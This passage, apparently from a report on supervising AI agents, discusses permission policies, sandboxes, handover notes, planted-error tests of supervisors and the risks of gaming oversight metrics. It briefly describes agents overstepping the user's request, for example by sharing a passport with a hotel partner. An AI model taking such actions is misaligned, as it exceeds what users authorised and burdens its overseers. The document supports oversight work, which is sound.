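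Reducing the number of requests alone is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

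The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked a smaller share of the seven excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, they had approved 133 when the agent asked. A request might work better if it showed how the action differs from the task, such as "You asked for a hotel booking. This would also send your passport to the hotel's partner." Yan's study did not test such wording.

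Limiting what an agent can reach also saves supervisors' attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent may act freely, reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. The sandbox protects people only if someone has set its boundaries correctly.

Before choosing an agent, a deployer should also compare how much human review each candidate needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2 per cent of its work and the other for 29.6 per cent. The system that needed less review probably signalled more clearly which cases needed a person.

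### Handover and practice without the agent

When the clerk goes on holiday, a colleague needs to know what she knows. One developer in Park and colleagues' study had a command that saved the current work and the next steps to a file as a reminder for later. A note for another person needs more explanation, because the reader was not there when the work was done.

The clerk might write: "Brandt's payment is on hold. The agent assumes eight pallets are missing. I saw a second lorry, but the warehouse hasn't confirmed the delivery. Open every partial delivery before you approve it. The agent stored two rules on Tuesday and I haven't checked either. After six o'clock nobody can cut off its access to the bank." Her note separates what she saw from what the agent inferred, a distinction the agent in Richard and colleagues' command post failed to make. Before she leaves, her colleague could tell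 her which payments he would open first and why, so she can correct him if he names the wrong ones.

The agent can draft the note, but the software should fill in the open payments and stored rules from its own records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts and enforced breaks for long or high-stakes work. Each shift change adds a handover where information can get lost, so a deployer shouldn't make shifts shorter than supervisors need to stay attentive.

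Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues occasionally rewrote a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". The clerk could process 20 invoices a month herself, including some partial deliveries and foreign credit notes, before seeing what the agent did with them.

If the clerk writes down her own answer first, the agent's answer can't influence it. Comparing the two answers also gives the wholesaler a small sample for estimating the agent's error rate, once someone has settled the disagreements. No study has established how much practice is enough. The wholesaler could begin with 20 invoices and increase the number if the clerk's own error rate rises.

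### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. If she approves everything, she makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors. The table compares her with two colleagues who each reject 60 actions. One picks them at random, and the other knows where the agent tends to fail.

| | Approves everything | Rejects 60 at random | Rejects 60 with knowledge |
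|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Right decisions | 950 (95%) | 896 (89.6%) | 970 (97%) |
| Errors caught | 0 of 50 | about 3 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right actions rejected | 0 of 950 | about 57 of 950 | 20 of 950 |

The approval rate is the same for the supervisor who knows the agent and the one who picks at random. The share of correct decisions is also a poor measure, because it differs by only two percentage points between the supervisor who catches 40 errors and the one who catches none. A deployer needs the error rates for over-reliance and under-reliance, which correspond to the last two rows.

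Asking supervisors how confident they are would not help, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, most rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. But this only worked for comparing one person's ratings with each other, and comparing ratings between people gave little indication of who had checked more.

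### Predictions, planted errors and retests

A prediction test shows whether a supervisor knows where the agent fails. In April, after the model update, the wholesaler could give the clerk 20 documents without the agent's output and ask her to mark the ten that the agent got wrong. The set would contain ten partial deliveries, all of which the agent got wrong, and five foreign credit notes and five domestic invoices, all of which it got right.

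If the clerk has understood the change notice, she will mark the partial deliveries and find all ten failures. If she still relies on the old limitation statement, she will mark the five credit notes, guess the rest and find about three. Someone guessing throughout would find eight or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The test therefore measures both whether she read the notice and whether it replaced her old understanding.

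The clerk may know which documents are risky and still miss an error when she opens one. The wholesaler can test how well she spots errors by planting some, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It adds a few altered payments to her queue, and the software keeps them from reaching the bank even if she approves them. The planted errors should look as plausible as real ones, because people readily notice obvious errors.

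A test needs many planted errors to give reliable results. If the clerk catches 16 of 20, her true catch rate could be between about 56 and 94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Planting 20 errors at two a week takes ten weeks. Planting many more each week would speed up the test, but she might then start looking for them instead of doing her normal work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence about one person, so the wholesaler would do better to combine the results of several clerks.

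The timing of feedback also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Six people provided those 11 attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the clerk may be unusually alert for the next few documents if the wholesaler reveals a planted error as soon as she has dealt with it. Immediate feedback suits training, but a report at the end of the week distorts the measurement less.

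Retesting supervisors shows whether they improve. Participants in the same experiment saw the results of their first three tasks before they did the other three. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. They checked about as often as before and their confidence hardly changed, but more of them recognised the defect. Every participant received the feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement.

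The wholesaler should repeat both tests after each significant change in the agent, using new documents so that nobody can answer from memory. It could also compare two versions of a notice before sending one out. Half of its clerks would read "improved accuracy" and the other half would read about partial deliveries. All would then review the same old invoices, so no money would be at risk. This would provide the direct evidence on change notices that is still missing.

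### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that testing supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance. They propose tracking how long supervisors spend on reviews, how often they overrule the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. An employer could later use the same data to judge supervisors' performance or decide whom to dismiss.

More intrusive monitoring would not necessarily be more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. An employer that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would have penalised the better supervisors. People who fixed a defect spent more of the task not typing (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it), possibly because they were reading and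 thinking.

Any of these measures can also fail once people have a reason to improve their score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Participants who fixed a defect took almost twice as long as those who missed it. But if the wholesaler set a minimum review time, the clerk could leave an invoice open without reading it. If it wanted more rejections, she could reject 6 per cent of invoices at random. Managers can also game the measure by planting easy-to-find errors before an audit.

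The wholesaler can limit both problems by telling the clerks that it plants errors, reporting results for the team as a whole, and keeping individual scores out of performance reviews. It should also drop targets for how many invoices each clerk clears, since these reward quick approval. If most of the team misses the same planted error, the wholesaler should first check whether the notice described that error clearly and whether the screen showed it.
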